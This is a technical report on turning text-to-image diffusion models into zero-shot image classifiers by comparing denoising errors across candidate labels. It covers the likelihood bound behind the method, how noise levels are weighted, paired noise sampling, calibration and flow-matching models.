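# Diffusion models as zero-shot image classifiers: method, accuracy, cost and biases

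## How can a model that generates images also classify them?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random static and removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen are diffusion models that produce a picture to match a typed description, called a prompt. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) independently showed, in the same month, that such models can also label pictures with no further training. Their method adds noise to a photograph, has the model remove that noise under each candidate label, and picks the label under which the model removes it most accurately. A classifier that works this way is called a *diffusion classifier*.

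### Two kinds of classifier

Most image classifiers are discriminative, which means they estimate the probability of each label y given an image x, written p(y | x). Training adjusts them to make these probabilities accurate on labelled examples. To recognise cats, such a classifier only needs to represent what distinguishes them from the other labels on its list.

A generative classifier starts from the reverse quantity, p(x | y): how probable is this exact image, among all possible images, if the label is "cat"? That is much harder to learn, since it amounts to learning what pictures of cats look like, fur and sofa included. Bayes' rule then gives the label probabilities:

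p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / [sum over all labels y′ of p(x | y′) · p(y′)]

Here p(y) is the class prior, the frequency one assumes for each label before looking at the image.

A generative model might give a photo a probability of 0.0006 under the label "cat" and 0.0002 under "dog". (These numbers are invented, and far too large for a real photo.) To classify the photo, we multiply each number by how common its label is. Each label's probability is then its product divided by the sum of the two products. If cats and dogs are equally common, the probability of "cat" is 0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.0001), or 75%. If nine photos in ten show dogs, the model's two numbers stay the same, but the products become 0.00006 and 0.00018, so the probability of "cat" drops to 25% and the answer changes to "dog".

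Li et al. and Clark and Jaini assume that all labels are equally common, so the prior cancels and the best label is the one with the highest p(x | y). Clark and Jaini note that they could not have learned a prior without labelled examples from the task. The assumption does little harm on a benchmark with roughly balanced classes, but it could do considerable harm in medical screening, for example, where nearly every image belongs to one class.

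Even a small colour image of 64×64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and the probability of any exact combination is vanishingly small, so researchers work with logarithms. With equal priors, only the difference between the logarithms matters. Values of −9,000.0 for "cat" and −9,001.1 for "dog" again give roughly 75% to 25%, because 1.1 is about the natural logarithm of three. A generative classifier therefore depends on tiny differences between very large numbers, and an error of one part in a thousand in either number would be much larger than the difference itself.

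### How a diffusion model works

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that diffusion models could generate high-quality images, and their recipe is still the easiest one to explain. Take a clean image x₀ and a timestep t between 1 and 1,000, which sets how much noise to add. Draw a field of random Gaussian noise ε of the same shape as the image, and mix the two:

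x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the noised image at timestep 100 is about 0.95 times the original plus 0.32 times the noise. At timestep 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at timestep 1,000 the original's weight is below 0.01.

The model's main network, the *denoiser*, takes the noised image and the timestep and estimates the noise. In each training step, the computer picks an image, a timestep and some noise at random, mixes the image and noise according to the timestep, and measures the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this difference, called the *denoising error*. Because the noised image is known, rearranging the formula above turns an estimate of the noise into an estimate of the clean image. Some papers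 measure the error in the noise and others in the clean image.

To generate a picture, Ho and colleagues start from pure noise and apply the denoiser 1,000 times, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. A *denoiser pass* is one run of the denoiser for one label, one noise level and one noise sample. Measuring the denoising error on an existing photo doesn't require those 1,000 steps, because the mixing formula gives the noisy photo at any timestep directly. A classifier can therefore test a label at a given noise level with a single pass.

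Conditioning links the denoiser to labels. During training, the denoiser also receives a description of the image, either a class number or a caption. The description helps because noise destroys information. At timestep 500, many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. A caption such as "a golden retriever on a lawn" rules most of them out, so using captions lowers the denoiser's error, and training leads it to use them. A wrong caption shifts the estimate towards the wrong sort of image, which tends to raise the error.

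Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, illustrate the method with a picture of a dog whose surface has the texture of clocks. They add noise, reconstruct the picture once for each class using the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name, and choose the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. The denoising error stands in for p(x | y), the likelihood of the image given the class, which this kind of diffusion model cannot compute directly. A lower bound on that likelihood, the ELBO, justifies the substitution.

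### Pixels, latents and class labels

Diffusion models differ in what they add noise to. Imagen, which Google researchers introduced in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), adds it to pixels. T5, a language model pretrained on text alone, turns the prompt into numbers. A diffusion model then makes a 64×64 image, and two more enlarge it. Clark and Jaini use only the 64×64 model for classification. The enlarging models depend so heavily on the smaller image that the prompt barely affects their output, and adding their scores to those of the 64×64 model did not help.

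Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image rather than its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed for training. The strongest pixel-based models took 150 to 1,000 GPU days to train, and much of that computation went on detail that people cannot see. The method first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a smaller array, called a latent, and expand it again. The diffusion model then learns to denoise latents. Text enters through cross-attention, a type of layer that lets each part of the image draw on the relevant parts of the prompt. A diffusion classifier that uses Stable Diffusion therefore measures denoising error in the latent, so any detail that the autoencoder discards cannot count for or against a label.

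According to the overview *Generative Models* (August 2026), nearly all large image and video generators work in latent space, and the most common design is a diffusion transformer conditioned on text.

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced DiT, the original diffusion transformer. Earlier diffusion models used a convolutional network called a U-Net as their denoiser, while DiT uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder first compresses a 256×256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to a 32×32×4 latent of 4,096 numbers. The transformer then cuts the noised latent into patches and processes them as a sequence.

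DiT is a diffusion model conditioned on the timestep and a class label, not on text. Peebles and Xie trained it only on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photos in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test of image classification. A classifier made from DiT has therefore learned from labelled examples of its task, like any ordinary ImageNet classifier. This makes it less flexible than one made from Stable Diffusion, but it let Li and colleagues compare it fairly with discriminative models trained on exactly the same images.

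### CLIP and zero-shot prompting

The natural comparison for text-to-image models is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Radford and colleagues trained the encoders together on 400 million images from the internet and the accompanying text. Each training step used 32,768 image-caption pairs and adjusted the encoders to bring the embeddings of true pairs closer together and push those of all mismatched pairs apart.

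CLIP is discriminative, meaning that it learns which caption goes with which image but doesn't model how images look. Radford and colleagues chose this objective partly to save computation, citing earlier findings that generative image models needed over ten times as much to reach the same performance.

CLIP can classify images without new training. One writes a caption for each label, embeds the captions and the image, and picks the caption whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the classifier has seen no labelled examples of the task. In 2021 the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.

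The wording of the captions affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, so the caption "crane" is ambiguous. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the word can also mean an athlete. Captions on the internet are also seldom one word long. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." was a good default and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. Clark and Jaini took their templates and class names from CLIP, and Li and colleagues also reused CLIP's prompts without tuning them for Stable Diffusion.

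These classifiers are called "zero-shot", but Li and colleagues note that nobody knows how closely the test images resemble the training images, because the training sets are enormous scrapes of the web. Stable Diffusion also shares a type of text encoder with the CLIP models it is compared against. Version 1.4, which Clark and Jaini tested, uses CLIP's own text encoder, and version 2.0, which Li and colleagues tested, uses the one from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. When Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP classify an image differently, the difference therefore comes mostly from how each connects text to images, and less from how each encodes the text.

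### The argument before 2023

Generative classifiers can outperform discriminative ones when training data is scarce. The usual objection to them is that they solve a more general problem than classification requires, and Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, quote Vladimir Vapnik's advice against doing so. They tested this advice by comparing naive Bayes, which is generative, with logistic regression, which is discriminative. Both methods draw the same kind of boundary between classes but fit it differently. Ng and Jordan proved that logistic regression does at least as well given unlimited training examples, but that naive Bayes can get close to its own, higher error floor with far fewer. Under some conditions, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while logistic regression needs a number proportional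 to the number of parameters.

It is unclear how much this tells us about deep networks, since Ng and Jordan's proofs concern linear classifiers. Hinton made a case for generative learning in deep networks in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (2006). He argued that a label carries very little information, at most 3.3 bits when there are ten classes, whereas an image is full of structure that a network can learn from without labels. The paper's main method was to learn features from unlabelled images and then fine-tune them for classification.

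Hinton also tried a method closer to a diffusion classifier, in which one network learned handwritten digits and their labels together. To classify a new digit, the network paired the image with each of the ten labels and chose the label with the lowest "free energy", a score that is lower for pairs to which the network assigns a higher probability. It misclassified 1.25% of the test digits. Networks that Hinton pretrained generatively and then fine-tuned discriminatively misclassified about 1.12%, and Hinton remarked that generative models rarely beat good discriminative ones at classification.

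*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) brought score-based models, close relatives of the diffusion models described above, to classification. Their continuous-time form makes it possible to compute the likelihood of an image by solving a differential equation. Training a separate model for each class led to overfitting, because each had only a tenth of the data, so Zimmermann and colleagues trained a single model with the label as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, picking the label that gave the highest likelihood was right 95.04% of the time. A comparable discriminative network scored 95.42%, and the best earlier generative classifier in their comparison scored 92.9%. The strongest discriminative model of the day, pretrained on far more data, scored 99.5%.

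Each of these classifiers still learned from labelled examples of its own task. Text-to-image models don't need such examples, because they learn from captions and any label written in words can be a prompt.

### Three ways to get a classifier out of a diffusion model

Instead of scoring labels by denoising error, one can use a diffusion model to generate labelled images and train an ordinary classifier on them. Li and colleagues used this method as a baseline, generating images with Stable Diffusion from the class names and training a ResNet-50 on them. The method is zero-shot because it uses no real labelled photos, but the classifier may learn quirks of synthetic images that real ones lack.

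One can also use the denoiser as a source of features, much as in Hinton's main recipe. As a baseline, Li and colleagues fed lightly noised real images (timestep 100) into Stable Diffusion and trained a classifier on the activations from the middle of its U-Net. This requires a labelled training set, so it is not zero-shot. In their 2023 tests, direct scoring beat the synthetic-image route on every dataset and the feature route on most.

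This report is about direct scoring, and "diffusion classifier" refers only to that route. Direct scoring is the only one of the three routes that uses the generative model itself as the classifier, by applying Bayes' rule, so there is no second network to train.

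## How does denoising error become a class prediction?

The denoising error can be used in place of p(x | y) because it comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, log p(x | y). Both Li et al. and Clark and Jaini simplify that bound in ways that theory only partly supports.

### From likelihood to squared error

The T = 1,000 steps of generation form a chain from pure noise, x_T, to the finished image, x₀. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the denoiser sets. The probability of one particular chain is easy to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of its steps. But a great many chains can end in the same photo, so the probability of the photo is an integral over all of them:

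p(x₀ | y) = ∫ p(x_T) · p(x_{T−1} | x_T, y) · … · p(x₀ | x₁, y) dx₁ … dx_T

For a 64×64 colour image, this integral runs over about 12 million variables, and nobody can evaluate it.

The usual way round this is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Adding noise to the photo step by step also produces a chain, and every such chain leads back to the right photo. If q is the distribution of these chains, then

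log p(x₀ | y) ≥ E_q [ log p(x₀, …, x_T | y) − log q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀) ]

where E_q means the average over q. The right-hand side never exceeds the left, and one can estimate it by noising the photo at random and averaging.

Because every step is Gaussian in both directions, comparing the two chains mostly comes down to comparing the means of their steps. The difference between those means is proportional to the difference between the noise that went in and the noise the denoiser predicts. The bound becomes

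ELBO(x₀, y) = − Σ_t w_t · E‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, y)‖² + E[log p(x₀ | x₁, y)] + C

Here ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over every number in the image or latent. The sum runs from t = 2 to T, with a fixed weight w_t for each timestep. C is the same for every label. The middle term, the reconstruction term, covers the last denoising step, from x₁ to the clean image.

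Li and colleagues drop the reconstruction term and set every weight to 1. They use equal weights because Stable Diffusion was trained with them, and departing from the training weights reduced accuracy. The exact bound weights timesteps very differently. *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (Li and Yan, 2024) analyses a standard choice in which the weight w_t is (1 − α_t) / (2(α_t − ᾱ_t)), where 1 − α_t is the amount of noise that step t adds. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, w_t is about 0.6 at timestep 2 and 0.0055 at timestep 500, so the bound weights an error on an almost clean image about a hundred times as heavily as the same error halfway through.

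They drop the reconstruction term because, they say, it is typically small. Li and Yan show that the term is large, but that dropping it is harmless because it is nearly the same for every image and label and so cancels in any comparison. The term is close to −d · (1 + log(2πβ₁)) / 2, where d is the number of values in the image and β₁ is the amount of noise in the first step. With Ho and colleagues' β₁ of 0.0001, this is about 39,000 for a 64×64 colour image, whereas a difference of one or two between labels can determine the prediction.

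With equal class priors, the rule that remains is to choose the label y with the smallest average error:

ŷ = argmin_y E‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, y)‖²

The average runs over random timesteps and random noise. Li and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Draw a timestep t between 1 and 1,000 and a noise field ε.
2. Mix the noise into the photo (or its latent) to get x_t.
3. Run the denoiser on x_t once for each label and record the squared error.
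4. Repeat N times with new timesteps and noise, average each label's errors, and return the label with the lowest average.

Without pruning, this takes N denoiser passes for every label.

### Noise error and clean-image error

Clark and Jaini measure the error in the predicted clean image instead, and give each timestep a weight of their own. Their formula looks different, but one line of algebra connects the two. The mixing formula gives x₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t, and putting the predicted noise in place of ε gives the predicted clean image x̂₀. Subtracting one from the other and squaring leaves

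‖ε − ε̂‖² = SNR(t) · ‖x₀ − x̂₀‖², with SNR(t) = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as t grows. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, it is about 8.7 at timestep 100 and 0.085 at timestep 500, where little of the photo is left. The same error in the predicted noise therefore produces a clean-image error about a hundred times larger at timestep 500 than at timestep 100.

Any weighting of one error is therefore also a weighting of the other, and the published rules differ only in their weights. In this table, t runs from 0 to 1 in Clark and Jaini's weight.

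| Scoring rule | Weight on noise error | Weight on clean-image error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ELBO | w_t | w_t · SNR(t) |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | SNR(t) |
| Clark and Jaini | exp(−7t) / SNR(t) | exp(−7t) |

### Why every label gets the same noise

The denoising error depends on the label, but much more on the timestep and the particular noise field. Li and colleagues found that averaging even thousands of samples was not precise enough to separate classes reliably. They therefore compared every label on the same noised images, so that the large variations cancel.

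The numbers in this example are invented. The photo shows a red fox, and there are three candidate labels. Each row is one draw of timestep and noise, which all three labels share.

| Noise sample | Red fox | Coyote | House cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 415 | 421 |
| 2 | 655 | 657 | 668 |
| 3 | 238 | 237 | 243 |
| 4 | 530 | 534 | 539 |
| Average | 458.75 | 460.75 | 467.75 |

The errors range over more than 400 units within a column but never differ by more than 13 within a row. "Red fox" still wins because its error is lower than that of "coyote" by 3, 2 and 4 units on three samples and higher by 1 on the other. If each label had its own noise, the result could easily have been different. For example, if "red fox" had drawn only samples 2 and 4, and "coyote" only samples 1 and 3, their averages would be 592.5 and 326, and the classifier would confidently answer "coyote".

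Statisticians call this a paired difference test. Drug trials use the same idea when they measure the same patients before and after treatment, so that differences between patients cancel out. In the fox example, the errors for one label have a standard deviation of about 178, while the fox–coyote differences have a standard deviation of about 2. To estimate the average difference to within about one unit, a classifier would need about 63,000 samples per label with separate noise, but about five with shared noise.

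In practice, the savings are smaller but still large. Clark and Jaini found that shared noise cut the number of samples needed by a factor of roughly 100 when they classified CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, with Imagen. Li and colleagues plotted the errors for a photo of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, using prompts with its correct breed and with "Samoyed", another white breed. They used four noise fields at all 1,000 timesteps. The errors varied greatly between noise fields, but the difference between the two prompts was much more consistent.

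The number of samples needed depends on how the average difference in error between two labels, μ, compares with the standard deviation of that difference across samples, σ. *BiGain* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on speeding up diffusion models without making them worse classifiers, bounds the chance that the true label loses to a given rival. If μ favours the true label, that chance is at most 1 / (1 + N · μ²/σ²) after N shared samples. When σ is five times μ, the bound is 20% after 100 samples and 5% after 475. The bound holds for any distribution of differences, so the actual risk is usually lower.

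If the wrong label has the lower expected error, however, more samples only make the classifier more likely to choose it.

### How far the score departs from the likelihood

The expected error can favour the wrong label even when the model's true likelihood favours the right one, because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The gap between the two measures how much the noising chains differ from the chains the model itself would assign to that photo and label, and it can vary by label. Suppose a cat photo has true log-likelihoods of −9,000.0 for "cat" and −9,001.1 for "dog", with gaps of 3.0 and 1.5 (all invented numbers). The bounds are then −9,003.0 and −9,002.6, so the classifier picks "dog".

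Li and Yan give conditions under which this cannot happen. They prove that if the denoiser is ideal for every label and the chain has many steps, the bound equals the log-likelihood up to a constant that does not depend on the label, so it ranks the labels correctly. An ideal denoiser has the smallest possible average error, which is not zero because noise destroys information. With many steps, any distortion in a real model therefore comes from its denoiser falling short of this ideal. A distortion that was equal across labels would not change the ranking either, but that seems unlikely for a model trained on web images, which show some things far more often than others.

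Their result also assumes the ELBO's own weights, which Li and colleagues discard. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that the exact bound classified less accurately than uniform weights when they tested both with DiT, the diffusion model trained on ImageNet's class labels. On 10,000 ImageNet validation images at 256×256 resolution, accuracy was 77.5% with uniform weights and 71.6% with the exact bound. At 512×512, the figures were 79.1% and 74.0%. This result would also fit Li and Yan's conjecture about training, that the denoiser's estimates are worst at nearly clean timesteps, which the exact bound weights most heavily.

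Clark and Jaini claim a different link to likelihood for their own weighting, exp(−7t). They argue that because this weight is monotonic, their score is still a variational lower bound under simple data augmentation. They rely on a theorem from Kingma and Gao's (2023) *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*. The theorem does require a monotonic weight, but the weight it refers to is not exp(−7t).

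Kingma and Gao write every common diffusion loss as an integral over λ, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio:

L_w = ½ ∫ w(λ) · E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

The ELBO is the case w = 1. If w never falls as the noise increases, the loss equals a weighted average of negative ELBOs for noised copies of the image, plus a constant. The weight at each noise level is proportional to how fast w rises there. If w falls at some noise level, the ELBO there has a negative weight, and that part of the score improves when a label makes the noised image less likely. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) derives the same result step by step and also discusses non-monotonic weightings.

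Clark and Jaini's exp(−7t) multiplies the clean-image error and falls as the noise increases. Converting it into Kingma and Gao's terms gives

w(λ) ∝ exp(−7t) / SNR(t) · |dt/dλ|

Whether w rises throughout depends on the model's noise schedule. It does with Ho and colleagues' schedule, so the claim holds. With the cosine schedule, which is also very common, w rises until t is about 0.44, falls by about a third until t is about 0.83, and then rises again, so the theorem does not apply. Clark and Jaini's appendix gives the weight as exp(−6t) instead. That also produces a dip under the cosine schedule, but of less than a tenth.

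Li and colleagues' uniform weights don't meet the theorem's condition either. Kingma and Gao list noise prediction with a cosine schedule among the losses that fail it. Where the theorem does apply, it concerns the likelihood of noised copies of the photo, not of the photo itself.

The derivation gives a squared error because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a squared distance. For zero-shot classification, however, Li and colleagues choose between squared and absolute error (the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms) separately for each dataset, although they call their method "hyperparameter-free". With Stable Diffusion 2.0, switching from squared to absolute error raised accuracy from 84.4% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 66.3% on Flowers102. It lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 36.8% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. Across eight datasets, absolute error was better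 on three, worse on four and equal on one.

Li and colleagues found this puzzling, since neither the theory nor Stable Diffusion's training uses absolute error. Choosing the norm by accuracy also requires labelled images, which a strictly zero-shot method would not have. The choice changes accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 and Flowers102, enough to matter when comparing classifiers. DiT required no such choice, because squared error was better on all four test sets.

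### Why the scores are not probabilities

Li and colleagues turn the average errors into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the negative of each label's score and divides by the total:

p(y | x) ≈ exp(−s_y) / Σ_y′ exp(−s_y′)

This softmax would be Bayes' rule with equal priors if the scores were exact negative log-likelihoods, but they aren't, and its output is very sensitive to their scale. In the fox example, "coyote" scores 2 units worse than "red fox" and "house cat" 9 units worse, so the softmax gives "red fox" 88%. Dividing every error by 16,384, the number of values in a Stable Diffusion latent, turns the sum of squared errors into a mean. The ranking stays the same, but each label gets about 33.3%. The exact bound sums the errors over timesteps, whereas Li and colleagues average them. At timestep 500, the bound would count each unit of error about 5.5 times, and the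 probability of "red fox" would be above 99.99%. The label with the lowest score wins in all three cases, so accuracy can't be used to tell which probability, if any, is right.

A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Clark and Jaini tested Imagen's calibration on CIFAR-100 using two measures of confidence. The first was a softmax over the scores, rescaled by a temperature fitted on a small held-out set. The second used the total number of denoiser passes the classifier needed to eliminate all labels but one, on the assumption that harder images need more passes. They converted this count into a confidence with a fitted sigmoid curve.

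The count of passes was better calibrated than the softmax. Clark and Jaini attribute the softmax's poor calibration to noise in the estimated scores. The softmax also needs a good score for every label, so it does not work with pruning, which stops scoring unlikely labels early. The count, however, gives a confidence only for the winning label, and fitting the curve requires held-out examples. This comparison covers one model on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about diffusion classifiers in general, but it gives users who need to know when to distrust an answer a reason not to rely on the softmax probabilities alone.

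### Models trained by flow matching

Some newer image generators do not predict noise at all. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching, which mixes image and noise along a straight line,

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

with t running from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. Since x_t is known, the velocity estimate v̂ also gives an estimate of the noise:

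ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · v̂

Substituting the true velocity for v̂ gives exactly ε. The noise error is therefore (1 − t)² times the velocity error and, as before, switching between them only changes the weights.

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) used this conversion to make the first classifier from the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 model. After the conversion, the model's own weighting of noise levels follows a logit-normal curve, which concentrates on the middle levels. Jeong and colleagues found that classification was better with uniform weights on the noise error.

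Those uniform weights can't be interpreted as a likelihood either. Plain flow matching satisfies Kingma and Gao's theorem because its weight, in their terms, rises steadily with the noise. Uniform weights on the noise error along the same path give a weight proportional to t(1 − t), which does not satisfy the theorem because it rises until t = 0.5 and then falls. As with DiT, Jeong and colleagues chose the score for its accuracy, and the theory does not explain why it works better.

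The conversion does not guarantee a working classifier. Liu and colleagues converted the velocity predictions of FLUX.1-dev, another flow-matching model, into noise and clean-image estimates, then applied the standard protocol. The model did "only marginally better than random guessing". With the same protocol, Stable Diffusion 2.0 identified the breed correctly in 81.0% of the photos in Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. Liu and colleagues left flow-matching models out of their other experiments to avoid confounding effects from the conversion.

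The conversion is algebraically exact, and Jeong and colleagues used the same kind of conversion successfully with Stable Diffusion 3, so flow matching alone is unlikely to be the problem. One possible cause is a mistake in matching the two models' timesteps or scales. Another is that FLUX.1-dev is a distilled model, trained to reproduce another model's output after it had been pushed towards the prompt. The derivation above assumes a network trained to minimise error on real images, which FLUX.1-dev was not. Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation, so it is unclear whether FLUX.1-dev is a poor classifier or whether this scoring method is at fault.

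## Which noise levels reveal the class?

The choice of timestep weights matters because the label affects the denoiser's prediction much more at some noise levels than at others. At an early timestep, the denoiser can infer the little detail that is missing from the rest of the photo, so it predicts much the same thing whatever the prompt. At a late timestep, hardly any of the photo remains, so the denoiser relies mostly on the prompt. It predicts a typical image for that prompt, which may look little like the actual photo even when the label is right. The label makes the most useful difference at intermediate timesteps.

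### Where the prompt takes effect

Jeong and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0. They added noise to it at several levels, then used SD3-m, the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3, to denoise each copy in 20 steps, once with the correct caption and once with an incorrect one. Starting from t = 0.1, the two captions gave nearly identical pictures. Starting from t = 0.96, the model followed the caption but overwrote the original scene. The caption changed the picture while preserving its structure only between about t = 0.73 and t = 0.93.

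On SD3-m's scale, the noised input at t = 0.73 is 0.27 times the image plus 0.73 times the noise, and at t = 0.93 the image's weight falls to 0.07. The useful range for this picture was therefore very noisy. But this is one picture, and a classifier makes one denoiser pass per noised copy instead of 20, so the range illustrates the mechanism but isn't a recommended setting.

The useful noise levels also depend on whether the classifier measures error in the predicted noise or in the predicted clean image. If switching the label changes the denoiser's estimate of the clean image by Δ, it changes the estimate of the noise by √SNR(t) · Δ, ignoring the sign. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, √SNR falls from about 3 at timestep 100 to below 0.01 at timestep 1,000. Δ is close to zero at low noise. It can be large at high noise, but there √SNR is so small that the noise estimate barely changes.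 A label's effect on the noise error therefore fades at both extremes. Its effect on the clean-image error fades only at low noise, so a rule that uses clean-image error, such as Clark and Jaini's, needs a weight that shrinks as the noise grows.

### One timestep or many?

Li and colleagues measured how accurately Stable Diffusion 2.0 classifies the photos in Oxford-IIIT Pets when it uses one timestep per label. Accuracy was highest at around timestep 500 of 1,000, where the image is less noisy than in the teddy bear example. At that timestep, the model adds about 0.85 times the noise to 0.53 times the image. Stable Diffusion 2.0 adds noise more gently than Ho and colleagues' schedule, so timestep numbers from different models are not directly comparable.

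Li and colleagues got the best results by spacing the denoiser passes evenly over the whole range of timesteps, rather than concentrating them on one timestep or a few. They also tried repeating timestep 500 with many noise fields and using a narrow band of timesteps around the middle. Every strategy improved with more passes, but those that kept reusing a few timesteps, such as 475, 500 and 525, improved much less.

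They suspect that reusing a few timesteps biases the estimate of the ELBO. That is probably not the whole explanation, because their uniform weights already differ from the ELBO's and classify better. Another possible reason is that different noise levels test different things. Diffusion models determine the coarse structure of an image at high noise and its details at low noise, so a photo of a cat might fit "fox" in outline but not in texture. More draws at timestep 500 reduce the random error in one test, whereas a new timestep adds a different test. If so, a timestep that classifies poorly alone can still improve the total.

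### Fixed weights and learned weights

The label has the least effect on nearly clean images, which may be another reason the exact bound did worse than uniform weights with DiT on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also tested both weightings on three related datasets, and uniform weights did better on all of them.

Clark and Jaini used labelled data to find better weights. They divided the timesteps into 20 equal buckets, estimated the clean-image error in each from roughly 100 noise samples, and fitted a logistic regression that gave each bucket its own weight. Then, looking only at CIFAR-100, they chose a simple function with about the same shape as the fitted weights, exp(−7t). As a check, they compared four weightings on Caltech101, a set of varied photos in about 100 classes, which they had not used until then. The table shows the accuracy of each weighting.

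| Weighting | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on noise error | 56.1% | 71.4% |
| Exact likelihood bound | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| Hand-made exponential | 68.9% | 73.0% |
| Learned from labelled images | 70.2% | 73.1% |

Here the exact bound beat uniform weights, by 5.9 points with Imagen. This is the opposite of the DiT result, so neither weighting is a safe default. Stable Diffusion's four results are all within 1.7 points of each other, and Clark and Jaini estimate that its accuracy varies randomly by about 0.6 points either way. Imagen depends more on the weighting because it classifies poorly at very low noise, which Clark and Jaini suspect is because it works on pixels rather than latents.

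Learned weights were about one point better on average across datasets, but Clark and Jaini left them out of their main results because learning them requires labelled images. The hand-made exponential was also designed using labels, but only from CIFAR-100, so its CIFAR-100 score isn't strictly zero-shot but its scores on other datasets are.

With Stable Diffusion's schedule, Clark and Jaini's exponential is equivalent to a weight on the noise error that roughly doubles between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9. Jeong and colleagues also tested exp(−7t), but their formula multiplies the noise error by it directly. If they applied the formula as written, their weight fell by a factor of about 270 over the same range, so they probably did not test Clark and Jaini's rule. Their weighting beat uniform weights on some tasks and lost on others with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, and it lost on eight of nine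 tasks with SD3-m. They take this as evidence that no fixed weighting suits every model, and they may well be right.

### Stable Diffusion 3 depends heavily on the weights

Jeong and colleagues repeated the single-timestep test in 2025 with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SD3-m. Each model classified images that the other had generated, taken from the team's Self-Bench benchmark. At every timestep, Stable Diffusion 2.0 classified some of SD3-m's images correctly. SD3-m had zero accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2.0's images at more than half of the timesteps, mostly the less noisy ones. The failure was worst in recognising objects. Guessing among the 80 objects would be right only about 1% of the time, so these timesteps seem to carry almost no information about the label.

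Uniform weights count those timesteps as much as any other. SD3-m's training weights did far worse still, and accuracy never exceeded 11% when SD3-m classified images generated by other models.

Jeong and colleagues then learned weights for each of seven existing benchmarks, using 5% of the data for fitting, 5% for validation and the rest for testing. To avoid overfitting, they made the weight a cubic polynomial in t, which has only four coefficients. The denoiser's errors stay fixed during fitting, so fitting takes under a minute for fewer than 1,000 images.

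The largest gain was on CLEVR binding, where accuracy rose from 63% to 98%. The task is to pick the caption that gives each object in a computer-drawn scene its correct colour. On WhatsUp A, where the task is to identify one object's position relative to another, accuracy rose from 30% to 42% (chance among the four positions is 25%). Across all seven benchmarks, the average gain was about 12 points for SD3-m but only two or three points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, although these older models gained eight or nine points on CLEVR binding.

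One might expect that simply dropping the less noisy half of the timesteps would do as well. Jeong and colleagues tried this with SD3-m on four tests:

| Test | Uniform weights | Only t from 0.5 to 1 | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, pictures by Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Counting, pictures by Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| WhatsUp A | 30% | 31% | 42% |
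| CLEVR binding | 63% | 59% | 98% |

On the generated pictures, the simple cut recovered more than half of the gain. On WhatsUp A it recovered almost none, and on CLEVR binding it lowered accuracy. CLEVR binding was also the only task where exp(−7t) improved SD3-m's accuracy, from 60% to 75%. Both results suggest that the less noisy timesteps matter for this task, which fits other evidence that high noise makes binding errors worse. The useful range of timesteps therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

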